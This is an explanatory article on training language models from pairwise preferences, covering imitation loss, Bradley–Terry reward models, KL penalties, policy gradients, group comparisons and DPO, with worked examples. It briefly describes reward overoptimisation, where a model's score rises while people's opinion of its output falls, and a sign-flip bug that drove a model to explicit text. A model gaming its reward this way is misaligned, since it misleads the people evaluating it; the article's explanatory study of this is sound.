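# Training language models on pairwise preferences: from imitating text to optimising it

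## Imitation, fluent text and what a preference pair says

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements that one piece of text is better than another. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers, and many developers now also train it on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

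Researchers disagree about what preference training does to a model. Some think the comparisons supply a goal that imitation lacks, while others think the training still fits probabilities to data, much as imitation does. Some hold that it only shifts probability among texts the model could already write, and others that human comparisons do not define any single quantity that a model could maximise. These views are partly compatible, and all describe training that uses a model that predicts text, a set of judged pairs, and a formula that turns the judgements into scores.

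### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training chooses the parameters that minimise the average of −log p(text) over the training data, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, this loss has one term per token. A token that the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

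Developers first apply the rule to an enormous mixed corpus. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text without necessarily answering the user's question. Lambert gives the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a list of dated announcements and a remark about the calendar, much like a scraped web page.

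Supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, comes next. People (or stronger models) write responses to a set of prompts, and the developers train on those responses with the same loss as before. They leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and does not learn to predict questions. For a prompt x and a written response y of T tokens,

loss = −[ln p(y1 | x) + ln p(y2 | x, y1) + … + ln p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)]

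Every term in the loss contains a token of y, so imitation needs a reference response, an example text that the training treats as the right answer. The model also assigns a probability to any other answer, but the loss contains no term for whether that answer is good.

### What the loss leaves out

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI took on the narrow task of summarising Reddit posts. Their dataset had 123,169 posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by its poster. They began from a three-part complaint about likelihood training.

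First, the loss doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. One of their posts comes from a young man who is nervous about a first date at the beach. Suppose the reference summary contains the words "nervous" and "beach". At the first word, the model gives "nervous" a probability of 0.2 and "anxious" 0.6. At the second, it gives "beach" 0.2 and "mountains" 0.6. Each mismatch adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss, although a reader would hardly notice the first substitution and the second makes the summary false. The training step doesn't distinguish them either. It pushes down the raw score of each rival token in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it, so "anxious", a perfectly good word, is pushed down as hard as "mountains" and much harder than any gibberish token.

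Second, a model trained by imitation learns the demonstrators' mistakes as well as their good work, and a perfect imitator would make those mistakes as often as they did. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on a standard collection of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, their labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. They examined 20 cases in which the reference had lost by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those references left out a key point, and ten added information that was not in the article. This is probably because the references came from the "highlights" on the news sites, which are often written for readers who have already seen the headline.

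The remaining fault appears only when the model generates text. During training, every token follows human text, but during use it follows the model's own output. After one mistake, the model is continuing a text unlike those it trained on, and mistakes accumulate. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being a mistake, a 48-token summary would have a 38% chance of containing at least one. Stiennon and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for long texts. They also note that beam search, a procedure that looks for high-probability continuations, often improves quality but can produce repetition.

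The researchers give these faults as reasons for trying another method, but do not measure each one separately. Bad demonstrations could be fixed within imitation by collecting better ones, but the researchers lacked the resources to test this. A fair trial would have needed about as much labeller time for writing good summaries as they had spent on judging them. The failure to tell serious errors from trivial ones is harder to fix with better demonstrations. It matters because a model of finite size will not match its demonstrators everywhere, and the loss does not determine which mismatches should be removed first.

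Nobody could write enough references to cover all the good answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, typical for models of that period, there are 50,000^48, or about 10^225, strings of 48 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish. A fluent text is one that reads like competent writing of its kind, whether or not it is true or useful. If only one string in 10^200 were a fluent summary of a given post, there would still be about 10^25 of them, and the dataset holds one per post. A trained model spreads probability over many of these unwritten summaries, so it can produce sentences that appear in no dataset. But imitation doesn't teach it which summaries are better, and its own probabilities are a poor guide. When labellers compared summaries from preference-trained models, they preferred the one with the higher log probability under the imitation model no more than half the time.

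### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a judgement about which is better. Researchers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Either response can come from a model, so nobody has to write it in advance.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on the answers of several models. Two models answer the question of who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4, from OpenAI, answers Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was correct at its last update and advice to check a recent source. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer, presumably because the other name was out of date. But GPT-4's answer is also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the preference. Training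 on many such pairs could make a model wordier as easily as more accurate.

The judge may be a paid contractor, a user of a product, another language model or, where a rule decides, a short program. *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying Lambert's book gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lower-case letters only, where code can check which response obeyed. Most requests have no such rule, so the judges' instructions must set the criterion. Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling firms. They asked them to weigh, in roughly descending order of importance, whether a summary captured the essence of the post, was clear, was accurate, served the post's purpose, was short and kept the post's style. They gave no fixed rule for trading these criteria against one another and expected labellers to learn how with practice.

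Their labellers also rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the training loss used only the direction of the choice. Lambert reports the same of early work at Anthropic, where labellers used an eight-point scale and the researchers reduced each answer to a single bit. Training therefore treats a strong preference and a near-tie the same way.

The label also doesn't record whether either response is any good. One of the harder pairs in the summarisation data concerns a bride-to-be who dreads shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she did not explicitly express. Summary B is accurate but reduces the whole post to a fear of breaking down and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. A label from any one of the seven would have looked the same as a label on a pair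 everyone agreed about, and the researchers collected only one label for most pairs.

Lambert and Liu et al. both justify using pairs, despite how much they leave out, on the premise that people can compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's example is two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial model. There is no correct poem for either to match, and a reader who could not write a better one may still clearly prefer one of them. The premise is plausible, but comparing answers can still be difficult. The summarisation labellers agreed with one another on 72% of pairs, where coin tosses would give 50%.

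### From comparisons to scores

A pile of pairs is not yet something to optimise. The usual next step is to suppose that every response has a hidden score and that comparisons are noisy evidence about it. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact. Give each response a positive strength s, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

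Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so write s = exp(r) and call r the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 1 more than B, A wins 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 more, it wins 88% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability.

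The formula gives the odds of A beating B as s(A)/s(B), which assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at three to one, then A must beat C at six to one. Human judgements need not follow this rule, and sometimes they are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

To find the scores, researchers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and one response and returns a number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by taking the imitation-trained model and adding a new final layer with a single output. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judgement the labeller actually made:

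loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

This is logistic regression on score differences. The table shows the calculation for a few gaps. Its last column, one minus the probability in the second column, is how strongly a training step pushes on the gap.

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Probability that the chosen response wins | Loss | Push towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
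| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order dominate the training, and pairs that it already separates well contribute little. The loss uses no reference response, so both texts could be new, as long as one is labelled as preferred.

The loss also recovers some of the strength of preference that a single label omits, because it reflects how consistently one response wins. If 73 of 100 judges choose A over B, the total loss is lowest when the modelled probability is 73%, which corresponds to a gap of 1. Since most pairs get only one label, the network has to pool evidence across similar pairs and infer each pair's gap from the others. This inference is weakest when one response almost always wins. With a gap of 5, the lower-scoring response should win about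 seven times in a thousand, and with a gap of 6, about two or three times. Few datasets could show that difference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) accordingly recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

It is easy to read too much into scores of this kind. Stiennon and colleagues found that the summaries they had excluded for length scored more than 0.5 lower on average, and they described a summary scoring 0.5 lower as 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. Strictly, 1.6 is the odds in favour of the higher-scoring summary, which means it wins 62% of the time, a modest advantage.

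A more fundamental limit is that comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot show how responses to different prompts compare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted comparison, even if the constant differs for each prompt. Suppose that two poems score 6 and 5, and two answers to a tax question score −2 and −3. The data establish the gap of 1 within each pair, but not that the worse poem is better than the better tax answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between items that similar comparisons connect, so a dataset that compares poems only with poems cannot show how they rank against anything else. A network will still score both the poems and the tax answers, but the relation between those scores comes more from its architecture and initial weights than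 from anybody's judgement.

An unknown constant in the scores matters little for training, because a language model chooses among responses to the same prompt, and adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change which is best. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. Whether the Bradley–Terry assumption holds is more important. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated score converges to the real one up to an additive constant, but the proof assumes that a real score exists and that judgements follow it according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

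The formula is older than language models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places it in a line of paired-comparison models that runs from Thurstone in 1927 through Bradley and Terry in 1952 to Luce and Plackett. Chess ratings use the same curve on a different scale. In Lambert's account, Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons to game-playing agents in 2017. People picked the better of two stretches of play in Atari games, and a network fitted to their choices supplied the reward. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and the summarisation work followed a year later.

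### How far training has moved the model

The move to language models brought a new concern, that training could erase skills the model already had. A game-playing agent usually starts from random behaviour, whereas a language model starts with nearly everything it knows about writing. Developers therefore want to raise the score without moving the model far from where it started, so they need a way to measure that distance.

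The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw responses from the trained model. For each, divide the probability that the trained model gives it by the probability that the starting model gave it, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence. Suppose that the starting model answers a prompt with response A half the time and response B half the time, and that the trained model gives A nine times in ten. Then

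KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The figure is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the starting model had given A only 1% of the time and the trained model gave it 50% of the time, the figure would be 1.61, even though the trained model would still give B half the time. Making a rare response common raises the figure much more than making a common response more common, and the figure is infinite if the trained model sometimes gives a response to which the starting model assigned zero probability.

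Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the score while they trained the summariser with a policy gradient method, which samples responses and raises or lowers their probability according to their scores. The subtraction is the KL penalty:

full reward = r(x, y) − β × ln [p_trained(y | x) / p_start(y | x)]

They include the penalty because it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and because it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. Their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model ended up 14 nats from its starting point. By comparison, choosing the top-scoring of eight summaries sampled from the starting model amounts to a shift of 1.2 nats. A divergence of 14 nats means that the trained model gives its own summaries, on a geometric average, about 1.2 million times the probability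 that the starting model gave them. Over at most 48 tokens, that is about 0.3 nats per token, slightly less than moving from 50–50 to 90–10 at every step. With β at 0.05, the penalty for the whole divergence was 0.7 points of score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary that scores 0.7 points higher than another is preferred about two times in three.

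## View one: comparisons supply a goal that imitation lacks

The researchers who first trained large neural networks on human comparisons wanted to handle tasks that were hard to specify or demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is hard to write a formula for success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and if the robot has many joints and an inhuman shape, a person cannot easily show it what to do. But a person can watch two attempts and say which went better.

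*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same reasoning to text, for tasks where example answers are scarce or inadequate and automatic measures of quality are poor. When OpenAI announced its summarisation work, it said that developers usually want a model to give high-quality answers rather than imitate people.

On this view, imitation falls short because it provides no way to rank one new response above another. A reward model trained on the comparisons scores any response, including one that nobody has written or judged before, and training can then make high-scoring responses more likely. The comparisons therefore define what counts as an improvement, even among responses better than any of the demonstrations.

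The argument assumes that people are better at judging responses than at writing them. Liu and colleagues point out that politeness, tone and creativity are hard to capture in a single "correct" response. If people do judge better than they write, a model trained on comparisons can keep improving as long as judges can see a difference, whereas a perfect imitator would only match its demonstrators. Stiennon and colleagues therefore predict that reward modelling will scale better than imitation to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time, but their experiments did not test this.

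Judges could also rate each response on its own, but ratings proved awkward. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for scores from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the model's changing output.

### The training loop

Suppose that a user asks why their bread didn't rise, and that the starting model has only three answers to give:

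- A: "Bread can fail to rise for many reasons, including the yeast, the flour and the kneading."
- B: "Your yeast may be dead. Try a fresh packet."
- C: "Your yeast may be dead. Stir some into warm water with a little sugar, and replace it if it hasn't foamed after ten minutes."

All three are fluent. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, perhaps because vague answers are common in its training text. A real model has far more possible answers, but the arithmetic is the same.

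The developers begin by sampling answers from the model and showing them to judges in pairs. Suppose the judges prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time. A reward model that fits these judgements under the Bradley–Terry formula scores B one point above A, and C one point above B. Only the gaps matter, so the scores of A, B and C can be set to 0, 1 and 2. In practice, the reward model learns from judgements on many prompts, and it later scores mostly answers that no judge has seen.

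The language model now samples fresh answers, the reward model scores them in place of the human judges, and a training step adjusts the language model's probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 human judgements to fit a reward model, but sampled and scored two million responses in each training run. People could not have judged them all, which is the practical reason for training a reward model. The developers can then collect comparisons of the updated model's answers, refit the reward model and repeat the process.

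### Raising the score without a reference response

The training step tries to increase the average score of the model's responses, less the KL penalty:

objective = average of r(x, y) over responses y sampled from the model − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

At the start of training, the average score for the bread question is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. To increase it, the developers need to know how the average changes when they alter the model's parameters. They cannot find out by altering a response slightly and watching its score, because a response consists of whole tokens. A policy gradient gets round this by changing the probabilities of responses instead. It relies on a fact from calculus, that the rate of change of a probability equals the probability times the rate of change of its logarithm. This gives

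gradient of average score = average over sampled y of [r(x, y) − b] × gradient of ln p(y | x)

Here b is a baseline, often an estimate of the average score. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The last factor, the gradient of ln p(y | x), is the same quantity that imitation uses to make a reference response more likely. The policy gradient applies it to the model's own samples and multiplies it by each sample's score minus the baseline, so samples that score above the baseline become more likely and those that score below it become less likely.

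The table shows this calculation for the bread question. The pushes act on the logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. In this example, each whole answer has its own logit.

| Sampled answer | How often | Score minus average | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.5 | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| B | 30% | +0.5 | −0.30 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
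| C | 10% | +1.5 | −0.90 | −0.45 | +1.35 |
| Average push | | | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

C scores higher than B, but both receive the same average push because the model samples C only a third as often. Adding these pushes to the logits changes the probabilities to 0.49, 0.38 and 0.13, and raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.64. At the next step, C gets a larger push than B.

Imitation, by contrast, would make C, the best answer, less likely if a demonstrator had answered the same question with B. The pushes would be −0.6 on A, +0.7 on B and −0.1 on C, which is pushed down simply because it is not the reference. The policy gradient needs only a sampled answer, its score and the model's own probabilities, and the KL penalty needs the probabilities that two models give to that answer. Neither contains a reference response, although references may still have an indirect influence through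 the demonstrations that shaped the starting model.

Real models produce an answer token by token, but the reward model scores only the complete answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which applies this score at the end of the response and spreads the KL penalty over its tokens. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO with another network, as large as the summariser, to estimate a partly written summary's final score.

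### How the KL penalty keeps the search among fluent responses

Without the KL penalty, the optimum in the bread example is to answer C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that even with a perfect reward model, the optimum would put all the probability on the single best text, or on the few that tie for best. They cite experiments in translation, story generation and other tasks where models trained to maximise a reward lost fluency and variety.

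The penalty has no effect on the very first update, since the trained model and the starting model are still identical. It grows as they move apart. Training reaches the optimum when the penalised reward, r(y) − β ln[p(y)/p_start(y)], is the same for every answer. If one answer had a higher penalised reward than another, shifting some probability towards it would improve the objective. Setting them all equal and solving for p gives

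p(y) = p_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For the bread question with β = 1, the three products are 0.6, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row below.

| | A | B | C | Average score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
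| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Optimum without a penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, a model that always answered C would score 2 and have a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. That is worse than the 0.50 it would get with no training.

The formula also protects against nonsense, because it multiplies by the starting probability. Suppose a fourth answer is a string of gibberish to which the starting model gives a probability of one in a trillion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10. Without a penalty, the optimal model would always produce the gibberish. With the penalty, the gibberish gets a probability of about one in a hundred million at β = 1, about one in 17,000 at β = 0.5, and more than 99% at β = 0.25. So the penalty keeps the model to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model, as long as β is large enough for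 the size of the reward model's mistakes. If β is too small, the result is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the output falls.

Ziegler and colleagues deliberately relied on this protection. In one of their tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a novel in a happy style. They asked the labellers to judge only the style, and used the KL penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

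A programming error showed that the starting model supplies the fluency, while the scores determine which fluent answers become more common. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have led to incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language while driving the score down. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. In the bread example, reversing the scores at β = 1 gives optimal probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02, so the model would answer fluently but usually give the worst answer.

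The formula describes the result of training to completion, but real runs can stop well short of that. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, a classifier that rated how positive a text was, so they could estimate the best achievable score at each KL divergence. After two million samples, the model still scored significantly below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

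### A backflip nobody demonstrated

The clearest evidence for this view comes from a simulated robot called Hopper. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained it to do backflips without a demonstration, starting from random actions. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while Hopper practised to raise the scores the model gave it. After 900 comparisons, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright. The comparisons took less than an hour of the person's time, while Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

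OpenAI also reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The function produced a backflip, but it looked less elegant than the one trained on comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged elegance by eye, so this is more an anecdote about convenience than a measurement.

Their other experiments are easier to measure. On eight standard simulated robot tasks, the researchers hid the true reward from the learning algorithm and gave it only comparisons. With 700 human comparisons, the algorithm did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Atari games were harder, though with 5,500 human comparisons the method learned most of them to some degree. It never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

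Hopper had no prior training on backflips, so the comparisons must have supplied the goal. This is harder to establish for a language model, because its training text already included many good answers, and the comparisons might only make it more likely to produce them.

Ziegler and colleagues came closest to repeating the robot experiment with text. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise using 60,000 human judgements. In each one, a labeller picked the best of four summaries. This version never trained on the reference summaries, but labellers preferred its output to them for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred its output to that of an imitation-trained model for 97% of posts and 80% of articles.

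These are impressive figures, but the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Copying made its summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the imitation-trained model. But the labellers liked copying more than accuracy would explain, and slightly preferred a trivial program that repeats the first three sentences of the text to the model. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences to work faster. The comparisons had supplied a goal, but it reflected what the labellers preferred, which differed slightly from what the researchers intended.

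Stiennon and colleagues got better results with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model to the references 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model about ten times its size. Each project drew its training and evaluation labellers from a single pool. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because such an evaluation can show that the model fits those labellers' judgements but not that the judgements capture what matters.

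### Rewards from comparisons within a group

Developers can use comparisons directly, without turning them into a standalone score. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare the model's responses with one another during training. They worked on role-play, where a model answers in the voice of a given character and no answer is simply correct.

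For each prompt, the method samples a group of responses from the model and pairs them at random. A language model judge with written criteria compares each pair in both orders, because such judges tend to favour a response for its position. A response that wins both times gets a positive reward and its opponent a negative one. If the two verdicts conflict, the method treats the pair as a tie and leaves both responses out of the update. Longer winners get a smaller reward than the shortest winner, which discourages padding, and responses that differ in meaning from the rest of their subgroup get a bonus. The method then subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and updates the model using a policy gradient with a KL penalty.

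Suppose the bread model samples A, A, B and C, and the random pairs are A against B and A against C. If the judge is consistent, then B and C each get +1 and the two copies of A get −1, leaving aside the adjustments for length and variety. One round does not show that C is better than B. But the opponents change from round to round. If the judge always picks the better answer and ties count as zero, then C earns 0.9 on average against opponents drawn from the starting model, B earns 0.5 and A earns −0.4. Once training has moved the model to the probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, B's average falls to −0.59, because it now meets C most of the time. The same answer that training first encouraged is now one that it discourages. (Subtracting the average score has a similar effect in the ordinary policy gradient.)

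The method still turns a win or a loss into a number before the update, but it removes the network that scores a response in isolation, so it doesn't need to place every response on one scale. It does need a judge that is available throughout training. Here the judge was a model, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from people directly.

The researchers trained three small models, with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. On the largest, their method scored 4.99 for staying in character, compared with 4.88 for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common policy gradient method that scores each response separately and compares it with the group average. Some of that difference could come from the bonus for variety, so the version without the bonus is a fairer test. It scored 4.97 for staying in character and 2.81 for the general quality of its answers, compared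 with GRPO's 2.51 for general quality. Comparing responses directly therefore seems to help a little in this setting. But the model had scored 3.11 for general quality before this training, so both methods improved the role-play but made the general quality of its answers worse.

### Does the goal need whole texts and reinforcement learning?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that they combine two separate ideas, collecting people's preferences about a model's output and using reinforcement learning to maximise a score for whole texts. That score could come from anywhere. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that their own system separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. If preferences are what imitation lacks, reinforcement learning, which is expensive and unstable, may be unnecessary.

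There is good evidence that preference comparisons and reinforcement learning can each be used without the other. Ziegler and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models to write happy continuations, one using human comparisons and the other using a classifier built from Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human comparisons for 77% of passages, so the source of the score mattered a great deal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or policy gradient. Both examples are consistent with the claim that comparisons supply a goal, but DPO shows that reinforcement learning is only one way to pursue it.

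The objection also applies to how people give their preferences. Many faults have an exact location. If a summary of the post about a beach date says "mountains", it would be simpler for the labeller to mark that word, and training could then make it less likely in that context. A labeller who rejects the whole summary doesn't record where the mistake is. The reward model then has to be trained on many other judgements to detect what was wrong, and the policy gradient still has to isolate the tokens to change. A single below-average score lowers the probability of every token in a 48-token summary, and the 47 that were fine recover only over many samples.

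This seems right for errors like "mountains", although whole-text labels convey more about such errors than one might expect. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in reference summaries, so that the wrong person might appear to have done something. Their larger reward model, trained on judgements that never pointed to specific mistakes, scored the original higher 97% of the time.

But other faults aren't in any particular token. A summary may leave out the key point of a post even though every word in it is accurate and well chosen, and a labeller who checked it token by token would find nothing to mark. The labeller could mark where the missing point should have gone, but only after reading the whole summary and deciding what it lacked. The same is true of a story whose ending contradicts its beginning, or an answer that takes too long to reach the point. A text can be worse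 than another even when each of its tokens is reasonable given the ones before it.

In the robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues similarly found that comparing clips taught the system more than comparing single frames. No single frame of a backflip, for example, shows whether the robot will land on its feet. Longer clips were more useful per comparison, though less useful per frame. In Atari games, longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

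Summaries show the same pattern. When labellers rated them for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the original post, preference training improved all three, and coverage most of all. Coverage is a property of the whole text, so we would expect this result if whole-text judgements capture something that token-level marks would miss. But the models had also learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more. Labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length, so length accounts for part of the gain but not most of it.

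None of these experiments had one group of labellers compare whole texts and another group mark individual tokens in the same amount of time. Without such a test, the case for whole-text comparisons is strongest for faults of omission, structure and length, and weakest for a single wrong word in an otherwise good answer.

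## View two: preference training is still likelihood fitting

Imitation chooses the parameters that make the demonstrators' responses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. On the second view, preference training uses the same method but fits the judges' verdicts instead.

Training the reward model is likelihood fitting by definition, since it is a logistic regression on the labellers' choices. The next stage is disputed because it uses a policy gradient to raise the language model's score, which looks like a search for better responses. The best reason to think this stage is also fitting is that DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without any search.

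### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the model that best trades its score against the KL penalty:

p(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The usual way to use this formula is to plug in the scores and find the model. Rafailov and colleagues go the other way. Taking logarithms gives

ln p(y | x) = ln p_start(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x)

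and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β ln [p(y | x) / p_start(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

So if a model is optimal, we can read the scores off it. A response's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely training made it, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That last term looks like a serious obstacle, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and β ln Z(x) appears in both. It cancels, which leaves

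m = β ln [p(chosen | x) / p_start(chosen | x)] − β ln [p(rejected | x) / p_start(rejected | x)]

Putting m in place of the score gap in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−m))]

Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models, and the language model generates nothing during training.

The bread example confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities for the three answers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, compared with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at the start. The logarithms of the ratios of optimal to starting probability are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. The original scores were 0, 1 and 2, so each has dropped by 0.77, which is ln Z, and the gaps between them are still 1. A model that predicts the judges' choices correctly must have these gaps. Since its probabilities must also add up to one, they can only be 0.28, 0.38 and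 0.34.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that for any set of scores, some language model implies the same scores up to a constant for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so writing scores this way loses nothing that could be learned from comparisons.

The researchers tested DPO on the Reddit summarisation task with a 6-billion-parameter model. As judge, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The lead over PPO is small and could reflect how well the researchers tuned each method. The comparison with imitation is more relevant to this view. Training the same starting model to imitate the chosen summaries alone did not improve it significantly, so DPO's gain depended on fitting the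 judgements as well as the winning texts.

### What a training step does

The gradient of the DPO loss is

gradient = −β × w × [gradient of ln p(chosen | x) − gradient of ln p(rejected | x)], where w = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The first term in the brackets is the one imitation would use if the chosen response were a reference, and the second is the same term for the rejected response, with its sign reversed.

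As in the reward model, the weight w is the probability that the implied scores give to the wrong verdict. It starts at 0.5, where m is 0, and shrinks as the model learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. This is unsurprising, because a log-probability has no lower limit and nothing else would stop training from pushing the rejected response's down. β scales the step and also sets how far the probabilities must move before w shrinks. To reach m = 1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has to change by a factor of 2.7 if β is 1, and 22,000 if β is 0.1.

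Because w depends on how much the model has changed since training began, it can shrink while the model still favours the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1 and the starting model makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the chosen one. Once training has cut this to 2.7 times, m is 2 and w is only 0.12. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they found that even a starting model that had already had preference training favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

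Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. In the bread question, the judges prefer C, but the KL-penalised optimum also gives B a higher probability than C because the starting model favoured B three to one. DPO is fitting the target it was derived from. But Yuan and colleagues ignored the starting model's preference on pairs where it favoured the rejected response, and achieved an average relative improvement over DPO of 41% on tests of instruction following. This suggests that developers should not always want that target.

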